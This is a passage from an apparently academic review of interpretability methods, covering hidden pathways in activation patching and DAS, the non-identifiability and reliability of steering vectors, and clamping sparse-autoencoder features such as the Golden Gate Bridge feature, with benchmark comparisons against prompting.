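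*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect activation patching assigns to a component includes its interactions with other components, which scale with the distance between the original and patched activations. A small change limits this error, but it can still activate a hidden pathway.

### Clamping what comes afterwards

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at later layers. Their Hidden-Pathway Contribution has three steps:

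1. Run the model on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the intervention, and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token.
2. Repeat the intervention while clamping each of these neurons to its range, so that any value outside is cut back to the nearest limit.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears.

As a formula:

contribution = max(0, margin without clamping − margin with clamping) / typical natural margin

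The margin is the score of the answer given minus the score of the alternative. Suppose the margin falls from 4 to 1 and a typical natural margin is 3. The contribution is then (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so activity outside the natural range supplied as much support as the model usually has for its answer.

In the small network from Grant and colleagues, clamping distinguishes the bad success from the good one, which distance could not do. Unit 3 is always zero for natural A inputs, so clamping it to zero completely removes the bad success. The good success keeps its full score because it has a natural set of hidden units.

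The test also worked well for unit-visible pathways in language models, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00. These scores overstate its performance, though, because a planted silent unit has a natural range of exactly zero. Clamping the unit to that range is nearly the same as switching it off, which is how Liu and Chen decided which successes were wrong. They describe these cases as a sanity check.

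The results are much worse for in-range pathways, which are the informative case. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it was 0.94 for agreement but only 0.54 for pronouns. We should expect this, because a test that examines neurons one by one can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each layer's whole pattern of activity towards similar natural patterns before clamping. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but for pronouns it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. The exact figures are also somewhat unstable, since some AUROCs among successful interventions changed by as much as 0.21 when they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware.

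### What DAS learns when a pathway is available

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task with unit-visible pathways, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, depending on the model and kind of pathway. In GPT-2, for instance, DAS succeeded about 90% of the time, and at least 90% of those successes relied mainly on units that no benchmark prompt activates.

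DAS training rewards the desired answer however the model reaches it, so it will favour a planted pathway when that is easier to use. The natural signal for agreement is stronger, and in GPT-2 at most 7% of agreement successes ran mainly through unit-visible pathways. The share was higher in the larger models, reaching 76% in Qwen. Fewer pronoun successes, between 6% and 25%, ran through in-range pathways.

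To try to produce false successes, they also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction DAS had learned in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which activations varied most. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this version still succeeded 12% to 26% of the time with unit-visible pathways, and every success depended mainly on those pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have reported a weak but real representation of gender.

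A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS considerably. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, it cut the share of successes that ran mainly through unit-visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes were still at least 92% dependent on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen have tried the penalty only in GPT-2.

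### Models with nothing planted

These results would be alarming if ordinary models behaved the same way. To check, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified models, added the Mary and John task, and counted the successful interventions with a contribution above 1. There were more than 50,000 successful interventions across the four models.

In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the share above 1 was usually zero for standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, and never exceeded 0.8% for any type. This is an important result in favour of the methods, because the interventions almost never relied on neurons outside their natural range, even though many were larger than researchers would normally use.

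Even restricted DAS showed little sign of using hidden pathways in most models. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the learned direction and one other. Restricted DAS then succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. They think this is probably because the genuine signal extends over many directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect, so much of it remains after two are excluded.

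Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four high-variance directions excluded as well as the learned one, 49 of 154 and 47 of 155 agreement successes exceeded the threshold, or about 30%. On the pronoun task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 successes did. All of these cases came from edits at the last token. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of agreement examples, so the 30% is a share of a small number of successes, and most researchers would have no reason to run the search that produced them.

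Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they have no planted pathway that could be switched off to confirm the diagnosis. Later layers may also compensate for clamping, which can make the contribution look larger than it is. Two details suggest that some candidates exaggerate a natural signal instead of using a hidden pathway. They involved neurons that are normally active but had gone beyond their usual range. And when Liu and Chen excluded 32 high-variance directions instead of four, agreement candidates fell from 47 to 2, so the candidates seem to have depended on directions along which Qwen's activations ordinarily vary a good deal. That makes them less like a silent unit that suddenly becomes active, though it doesn't make them good evidence of natural use.

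### From planted pathways to ordinary models

Planting a pathway shows what an intervention does when the pathway exists, but not how often training produces one. Liu and Chen chose the number of units, where to put them and how strongly they act. A change of one standard deviation past the threshold moves the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3, which made the shortcut easy for DAS to find. The 81% to 100% figures therefore can't be used as an estimate for ordinary models.

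Among planted cases where Liu and Chen knew that a success was wrong, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of those that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The 0.8% rate in unmodified models came from DAS on GPT-2's pronoun task, where the threshold caught 90% of the planted unit-visible cases and none of the 71 in-range cases. If those detection rates carry over to unmodified GPT-2, only about 1% of its DAS successes on that task used anything like a unit-visible pathway. The result puts no useful limit on how many used in-range pathways.

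A comparison of success rates gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the clamping test. On the pronoun task, restricted DAS with 32 high-variance directions excluded succeeded this often:

| Model | Unit-visible pathways planted | In-range pathways planted | Nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12–26% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16–20% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 14–18% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
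| Qwen2.5-7B | 8–10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

If the unmodified models had contained hidden pathways as easy to use as the unit-visible ones, restricted DAS should have found them about as often, but it rarely did. In-range pathways are again much harder to rule out, because they barely raised the success rate even when Liu and Chen knew they were present.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in the usual test of circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers propose as explanations. The test replaces the signals outside a circuit and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Geng and colleagues altered known circuits and compared pairs of equal size. Sometimes the circuit that scored better on the test reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. This happened for 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs in models built around a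 known mechanism, and for 4.4% to 7.8% in ordinary pretrained models. Geng and colleagues could observe the failure in both settings because they only needed to compare answers. Liu and Chen's result is harder to carry over to ordinary models because they need to know which pathway to switch off, which they don't know in an unmodified model.

The clamping test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position. Tanyel and Ayvaz have some evidence that such pathways exist in unmodified models. At the 4,300 places where only the learned direction had a clear effect, holding attention fixed removed about 75% of the combined effect. Copying along a single direction never moves an activation further than copying the whole state would, so limiting the size of the change wouldn't exclude these cases. Most of these effects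 were small, though, so few would have changed an answer.

The term "hidden" is also ambiguous, because a pathway can be inactive on the tested sentences but active on other text. Liu and Chen's units are inactive on a few thousand sentences about keys, cabinets, kings and queens. In an ordinary model, a neuron that never responds to those sentences may be active when the model processes computer code or French. An intervention that used this neuron to produce "she" would be poor evidence about how the model chooses pronouns, even though the model normally uses the neuron for other text. Pathways of this kind are probably more common than ones that no input could activate, since training favors neurons that are useful on some inputs. To detect them, researchers have to compare activity after the intervention with activity on the task they want to explain, because a broad sample of text would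 make the neuron's activity look normal.

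## Different steering vectors with the same effect

Trained edits at many different attention heads made Alpaca-7B more truthful, so success at the chosen heads was poor evidence about where the model represents truthfulness. A similar problem can arise at a single location. Suppose researchers make a model more polite by adding a vector at layer 16, and a quite different vector added at the same layer works equally well. The first success then gives them little reason to think that the model represents politeness with their vector rather than the other one.

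### Making a vector for politeness

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, made steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They used 50 pairs of prompts for each trait, such as "Respond diplomatically to criticism from a colleague" and "Reply bluntly to someone who criticized you" for politeness. To get each vector v, they used the difference-of-means method described earlier, subtracting the mean activation at a middle layer on low-trait prompts from the mean on high-trait prompts. They then added αv at that layer while the model generated text, where α sets the strength.

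Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from pair to pair, such as the topic, but keeps any consistent difference. If the diplomatic prompts also tend to call for more formal answers, v will contain some formality.

### The null-space argument

For a small change to the activation, the change in the model's output is roughly linear, so a matrix J (the Jacobian) can describe it:

change in output ≈ αJv

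Suppose a nonzero vector n has no effect to first order, so Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, so v + n steers the model exactly as v does, to first order. The same holds for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors have this effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the steering vector is non-identifiable, meaning that nobody can recover a unique one from a model's behaviour.

A small example shows how different the equivalent vectors can be. Let the activation have two numbers, let the output be a single politeness score, and let J = (2, 1), so that the score changes by twice the first number plus the second:

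- v = (1, 1) changes the score by 2 + 1 = 3.
- n = (1, −2) changes it by 2 − 2 = 0.
- v + n = (2, −1) changes it by 4 − 1 = 3.
- v + 2n = (3, −3) changes it by 6 − 3 = 3.

The last vector is at right angles to v and has the same effect. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show how often a real model has such an n. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in the stream. There are far more tokens than numbers, so there may be no n with exactly zero effect.

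### Adding random directions

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector v, used the sum to steer the models on 100 new prompts, and scored the outputs for the target trait with classifiers. They compared these scores with those from v alone using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible.

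Across ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. If v and the altered vector had the same effect, chance would still produce an average d of about 0.11 with 100 independent outputs per vector. The scores were therefore about as similar as such a test could show.

One result from a separate comparison across types of prompt fits less well. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 on the type of prompt used to make the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but noise increases the spread of the scores, which ordinarily makes d smaller.

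The more basic difficulty is the length of the added vector. They gave it length 1 but left v at its natural length. If v has length 10, the addition turns it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by half a percent. We would expect a steering vector to keep its effect after such a small change, whether or not the added direction lies in a null space. Models also tend to dampen small changes to their activations, and Llama-3.1-8B is among the six models tested in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

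Venkatesh and Kurapath tested an orthogonal vector as long as v, but they measured its effect on the model's next-token scores, not on the trait. A vector in the null space would hardly have moved these scores. For formality in Qwen, v moved them by a distance of 43.73, and adding the orthogonal vector moved them by another 40.93. Across the five traits, the added vector moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

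They interpret these figures differently, because the added vector shifted the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But the replacement removes the effect of v as well as adding the effect of the random vector. If the two effects are unrelated, the combined shift should be the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Qwen this gives √(43.73² + 40.93²) = 59.9, compared with a measured value of 57.78. The same calculation comes within about 7% of the measured value in nine of the ten combinations of model and trait. The orthogonal vectors therefore behaved like random vectors of that length.

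### Estimating the null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 86% to 94% of the activation space. They based this on activations from 200 prompts rather than calculating it from J. They counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably and found between 57 and 139. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 such directions. At least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would then be counted as null space, whatever role they played in the model.

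The amount of variation along a direction also doesn't show how strongly that direction affects the output. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a direction with a strong effect on the output may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in activations. The dormant unit in the three-unit network discussed earlier is an extreme case, since it never varied on natural inputs but had a large output weight. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that their estimate matches the null space of J.

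A more direct measurement supports a weaker version of the argument. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (*Shaped SAEs*, 2026) averaged Gemma-2-2B's Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer over 1,000 prompts and found that a few directions carried most of the effect. They call the weakest directions "quiet" and warn that these are "not necessarily an exact null space". Adding a modest amount of a quiet direction to a steering vector should change its average effect very little, though a large enough amount could still matter.

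### Different prompts, different Jacobians

Averaging also obscures the fact that J depends on the prompt. Suppose a second prompt in the small example has J = (1, 2). The three vectors, which had the same effect on the first prompt, now have different effects: (1, 1) still raises the score by 3, (2, −1) does nothing, and (3, −3) lowers the score by 3. Two vectors are interchangeable on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space of J for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that all prompts share one null space, on the grounds that the model's weights determine it.

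Ostrow and colleagues calculated exact Jacobians in four models for 96 prompts, ranging from Python code to poems. The average Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual ones. They also measured how consistently a direction acts, by dividing the length of its average effect across contexts by the average length of its effects. The result is 1 if the effect is the same every time and close to 0 if the effects cancel out. In all four models, the directions that the average Jacobian amplifies most were more consistent than random directions.

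This suggests another explanation for the small values of d. A random vector may change nearly every output but raise politeness on some prompts and lower it on others, so its effect on the average score would be small even though it lies in no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath come close to this explanation when they compare the effect of v to a steady wind and that of the added vector to turbulence. If they are right, v and v + n have similar average effects on a trait, which is a much weaker equivalence than producing the same outputs.

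### Near-opposite vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosines in this comparison ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the absolute value of d never exceeded 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was only 0.19.

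Vectors like these could in principle have the same effect if they shared one effective component and the rest of each vector had no effect. If the vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.54 means that the shared component makes up at most 23% of their squared length.

A simpler possibility is that neither vector changed the sentiment much. The comparison is only between steered outputs, never with an unsteered one, so two vectors with little effect would pass it easily. This is more likely given how principal component analysis works. It finds a line but doesn't determine which way along it the vector should point, so it can equally well return a vector or its negative. Three of the ten cosines are negative, so Venkatesh and Kurapath evidently didn't choose the signs to agree with v. If the vectors from this method had strong effects, we would expect some of them to push the trait the wrong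 way and produce a large d, but none did.

The sweep over steering strengths can't show whether the vectors from the second method steered anything. It includes a strength of zero, but it compares v with v plus a random vector.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. It compares difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama2-7B-chat, made with seven kinds of prompt. Some prompts included the answer, for example, while others had an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. On average, the vectors from every kind of prompt shifted the model towards the behaviour, and no kind was clearly better than the rest. Sampling error doesn't explain the different directions,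 because repeating the procedure with the same kind of prompt and at least 200 examples gave almost the same vector each time.

### Not unique, but not necessarily meaningless

These results support the conclusion that a steering vector isn't unique. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the vector represents nothing, but that doesn't follow. In the small example with J = (2, 1), the two orthogonal vectors split like this:

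(1, 1) = (1.2, 0.6) + (−0.2, 0.4)

(3, −3) = (1.2, 0.6) + (1.8, −3.6)

The first part is identical in both vectors and produces the whole effect. If the model represents politeness along (1.2, 0.6), both vectors contain that representation plus a component that has no effect. The vectors that Braun and colleagues made may be related in this way, though their results don't show it. In a case study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors from three methods, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, acted through largely the same circuit and shared some of their most important dimensions.

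A concept might also occupy several dimensions, so different vectors could point to different parts of it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests that steering may require identifying only the subspace for a concept, whereas editing knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within it. By that standard, two researchers with different politeness vectors could both have found the right subspace.

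Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that behavioural evidence alone does not justify the claim that a vector represents a concept. But a difference of means, like the truthful directions discussed earlier, also comes with other evidence, because the activations on polite and blunt prompts already differ along v. Steering then shows that pushing activations along v affects the output. These two findings do not show that the same component of v accounts for both. In GPT-2 small, the learned MLP direction failed because one part of it varied with the order of the names and a different part affected the answer.

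Some evidence for the content claim doesn't depend on steering towards a trait. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports that difference-of-means directions for concepts such as gender and wealth disturbed later layers more readily than equal mixtures of two such directions. Random directions and principal components showed no comparable difference from their mixtures. This suggests that the difference-of-means directions have a special role in the models' computation, though it doesn't show what each direction represents.

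### When steering goes the wrong way

The content claim also depends on how consistently a vector works. Early studies mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured "steerability", the slope of the model's preference for the target answer as the strength increased. Steerability varied widely from prompt to prompt. For several behaviours it was negative on almost half of the prompts, which means the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to produce.

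Part of the variation came from the question format. Models were easier to steer when the target answer had a particular label, "A" for some behaviours and "B" for others, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when making the vectors, so a simple imbalance in the examples can't be the cause. They conclude that in many cases the vector may not correspond to the intended concept.

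Braun and colleagues found similar results in Llama2-7B-chat. Steering shifted the model's responses in the wrong direction on about a third of all test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

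squared length of v / (variance of high-trait activations + variance of low-trait activations)

The ratio is high when the two groups of activations are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models.

Some of this correlation could arise because steerability and the ratio both depend on the length of v. Steerability measures the effect of adding multiples of v, so a longer v will usually score higher, and the ratio includes the length of v. But the average cosine between v and the individual differences doesn't depend on the length of v, and it predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

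To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known "true" direction mixed with many others. The ratio tracked how well the difference of means recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. If real models are similar, steering works well when v is close to the direction for the behaviour and badly when other directions are mixed into v. However, they built the artificial data around a true direction, so the experiment can't show that a real behaviour has one. The results from real models are also correlations, and all come from multiple-choice questions.

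Successful steering is stronger evidence for the content claim when the ratio is high and the vector works on nearly every prompt. It still doesn't establish what the vector represents, because any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts can produce a high ratio. If every polite prompt were also formal, a vector that met both conditions might represent formality instead of politeness.

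When a vector reverses its effect on a third of the prompts, the claim that it represents the behaviour in every context is doubtful. The model may still represent the behaviour, but in several directions or in a way that depends on the context. A reversal can also come from how later layers use a direction, since the vector (3, −3) raised the score on one prompt and lowered it on another only because J had changed. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by averaging over all the prompts.

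## Clamping learned features, from Golden Gate Claude onward

The politeness vectors depended on how researchers wrote the paired prompts, so a hidden difference between the prompts could end up in the vector. A sparse autoencoder avoids this because nobody picks a concept beforehand. Training produces a large set of directions, and researchers then label each one by what it responds to. Clamping a direction can then test its label against the model's output, which played no part in choosing the label.

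### From activations to labelled features

The approximate copy x̂ that a sparse autoencoder makes of an activation x is a sum of learned features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero on most inputs. Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ by minimising the copying error plus a penalty on the features' total strength. The penalty keeps the number of active features small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a given token, and the copies accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

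Researchers label a feature by collecting the input texts that activate it most and naming what the texts have in common, or having a language model do so.

To clamp feature i at a value v, researchers replace fᵢ(x) with v in the copy and then add back whatever the copy had missed. The other terms cancel, which leaves

clamped x = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

On a prompt where the feature is inactive, clamping is therefore the same as steering with the vector dᵢ at strength v. Templeton and colleagues applied the clamp at every token.

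### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, including ones in Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. It activated more weakly on similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions.

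Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at ten times the highest value it had reached on the autoencoder's training data. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it is an AI model and has none. With the feature clamped, according to Anthropic's announcement, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic also let the public talk to a clamped version, called Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours. Anthropic said this version would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would respond to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

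Templeton and colleagues called such results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. The announcement went a little further, calling the features "likely to be a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". But it acknowledged that knowing which representations a model uses doesn't reveal how it uses them. Templeton and colleagues also wrote that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether the features capture the model's computation.

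The demonstration is better evidence than a successful fact edit with ROME, because nobody searched for a direction that would make Claude talk about the bridge. The researchers labeled the feature based on texts where it was active, then used the label to correctly predict the output on prompts where it was inactive. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if the direction had nothing to do with the bridge, so the two are clearly connected in some way. It is still unclear what the connection is and whether the model relies on it in ordinary use.

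### What ten times the maximum can show

Anthropic described the demonstration as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise in that it altered the stream along a single direction. But it may not have been surgical in the philosophers' sense, because a value that the feature never normally takes may set off other processes in later layers. We can't tell from the output whether this divergence from natural activations was harmless or pernicious, in the terms used earlier.

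Templeton and colleagues report that other features also typically had to be clamped outside their observed range to produce interesting results, while values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense. They suspect that a single feature needs exaggerating because related features usually accompany it in ordinary text. This is plausible, but if it is right, clamping the bridge feature alone at ten times its maximum makes up for the absence of related features, and shows little about what the bridge feature contributes when they are present.

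*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a related criticism of the feature's label. On a median text where the feature is active, Anthropic's own automated ratings class the text as irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to mean little, and argued that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They may be right, but they took the label from the top of the feature's range and tested it far above that range, so the demonstration gives almost no evidence about what the feature represents at weaker activations.

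Researchers can test a feature within its normal range by setting it to zero on an input where it is active. Templeton and colleagues did this for many features on two prompts. A feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of zeroing it, so the most active features were not reliably the ones that most affected the output.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives better evidence of natural use for some features than for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. One feature was active on the names of computer functions that perform addition, even when a function did so only by calling another. Clamping it at five times its maximum activation led Claude to report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3. The feature was also among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer in unaltered runs where the model had to work out the result of code containing an addition. That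 estimate comes from gradients, not from removing the feature, but such estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the effects of removal on two example prompts. The two results support each other, because the estimate suggests that the feature does something in ordinary use similar to what clamping shows it can do.

### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature's label usually covers two roles at once. "Golden Gate Bridge" may mean that the feature becomes active when the text mentions the bridge, or that it makes the model write about the bridge. In the autoencoder's equation, the weights wᵢ determine when the feature is active, while clamping adds a different vector, the direction dᵢ. Training connects the two because dᵢ has to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature is active, but it doesn't measure how dᵢ affects the model's output.

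Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored the two roles separately. They started with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the conversion of the stream into token scores, directly to a feature's direction. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. They then computed two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20.
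- The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the 20 tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It takes the best-placed of them and calculates (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, then subtracts the same quantity for the unaltered model.

They sampled 100 features from every layer of two models, for a total of 2,600 from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Most features scored high on at most one of the two measures.

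Two features from the smaller model illustrate the difference. A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly produced "school school school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its top output tokens were forms of "hair", and amplifying it turned a sentence about a woman in the distance into one about a girl whose hair was a mess.

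A feature seldom scores highly on both measures because it would have to respond to a word and then promote that same word, and words rarely follow themselves. A feature's inputs can also have a clear pattern even when its input score is low. For example, a feature that was active on "she brushed her" and promoted "hair" would have an input score of zero. Both scores depend on single tokens, so they may miss features for more abstract concepts. This might partly explain the low scores in the middle layers, the region from which Templeton and colleagues took their features in a different model.

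The study does establish that the inputs that activate a feature are an unreliable guide to how it steers. When features were not selected, generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained a favoured token about 0.5 to 0.6 times on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, whereas discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. Part of the improvement is built in, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 favoured tokens, so a benchmark with separate labels gives a fairer test.

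### Prompting, plain baselines and features

Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the others they presented with it because they were easy to interpret, and said these features weren't representative. They had millions of features to choose from, so a few striking successes are weak evidence of how often a feature's label predicts the effect of clamping it.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared intervention methods on ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An intervention counted as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

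Interventions based on the logit lens and the tuned lens, a variant with a learned correction, generally did best among the interpretability methods. They succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while keeping coherence close to normal. Autoencoder features, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activations. In the three models that could follow instructions, asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. On harder targets, such as religious language or writing in French, no method except prompting was consistent, and one attempt to steer towards religion produced the question "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?" Prompting was again generally ahead on these targets.

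The logit lens had an advantage on the simple topics because it boosts particular tokens and the test looked for particular words. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the features' poor results mainly to how the features were labelled. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to concern beans, so it only sometimes led to mentions of coffee. The probes are more telling, because they steered poorly even though every one identified its topic with 100% accuracy on both training and test examples.

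Successful edits to the same topic could point in quite different directions, as steering vectors for a single trait can. Edits from autoencoder features were almost at right angles to those from the logit lens.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts from labels that language models had written for autoencoder features. Each method steered the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions per concept, five for choosing the steering strength and five for scoring. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

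They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text, measured by AUROC, for which random guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
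| Feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it.

Prompting ranked first at steering, and even the difference of means beat the autoencoder features. But the last three rows matter more for the question of what a label explains. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. Probes were among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. Across hundreds of concepts, how accurately a direction detected a concept gave little indication of whether adding that direction would produce the concept.

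Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to the automated labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss higher-level patterns, rather than to the features themselves. They also got these scores by adding each feature's direction instead of clamping the feature. When they tried clamping, the average fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This is odd because the two operations should be identical at the same strength wherever the feature is inactive. Their formula for clamping omits the step that sets negative feature strengths to zero. If their code also omitted it, clamping would have added a different amount at each token, even where the feature was inactive, which might explain the drop.

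### Choosing and labelling features more carefully

Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench test in the larger model, using their output score as a filter. Features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31. Their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved the results by about 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold improvement they describe holds against the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods were tested on all 500. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 in both layers.

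Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which the feature was often active, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs per forum that also passed a low threshold on the output score of Arad and colleagues. They then clamped the features in Gemma-2-9B, choosing the strength separately for each.

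In several cases, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. In one randomly picked example, the clamped feature was for alcohol, and the model answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then added a warning about excessive drinking. The comparison with AxBench isn't quite even, because the new labels were simpler and prompting did better with them too. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

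Their most interesting result came from removing the output score from the selection, which left them choosing features almost entirely by their inputs. Steering got only modestly worse, and most of these features still had the expected effect. That seems to conflict with the results from Arad and colleagues and from AxBench. The explanation may be that these features track topics. A text about alcohol is likely to go on being about alcohol, so a feature that tracks the topic so far also helps predict what comes next. This is less true of individual words, since "primary" is more likely to be followed by "school" than by another "primary". If this is right, clamping should confirm labels for topics much more often than labels for individual words, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature would be a favourable case.

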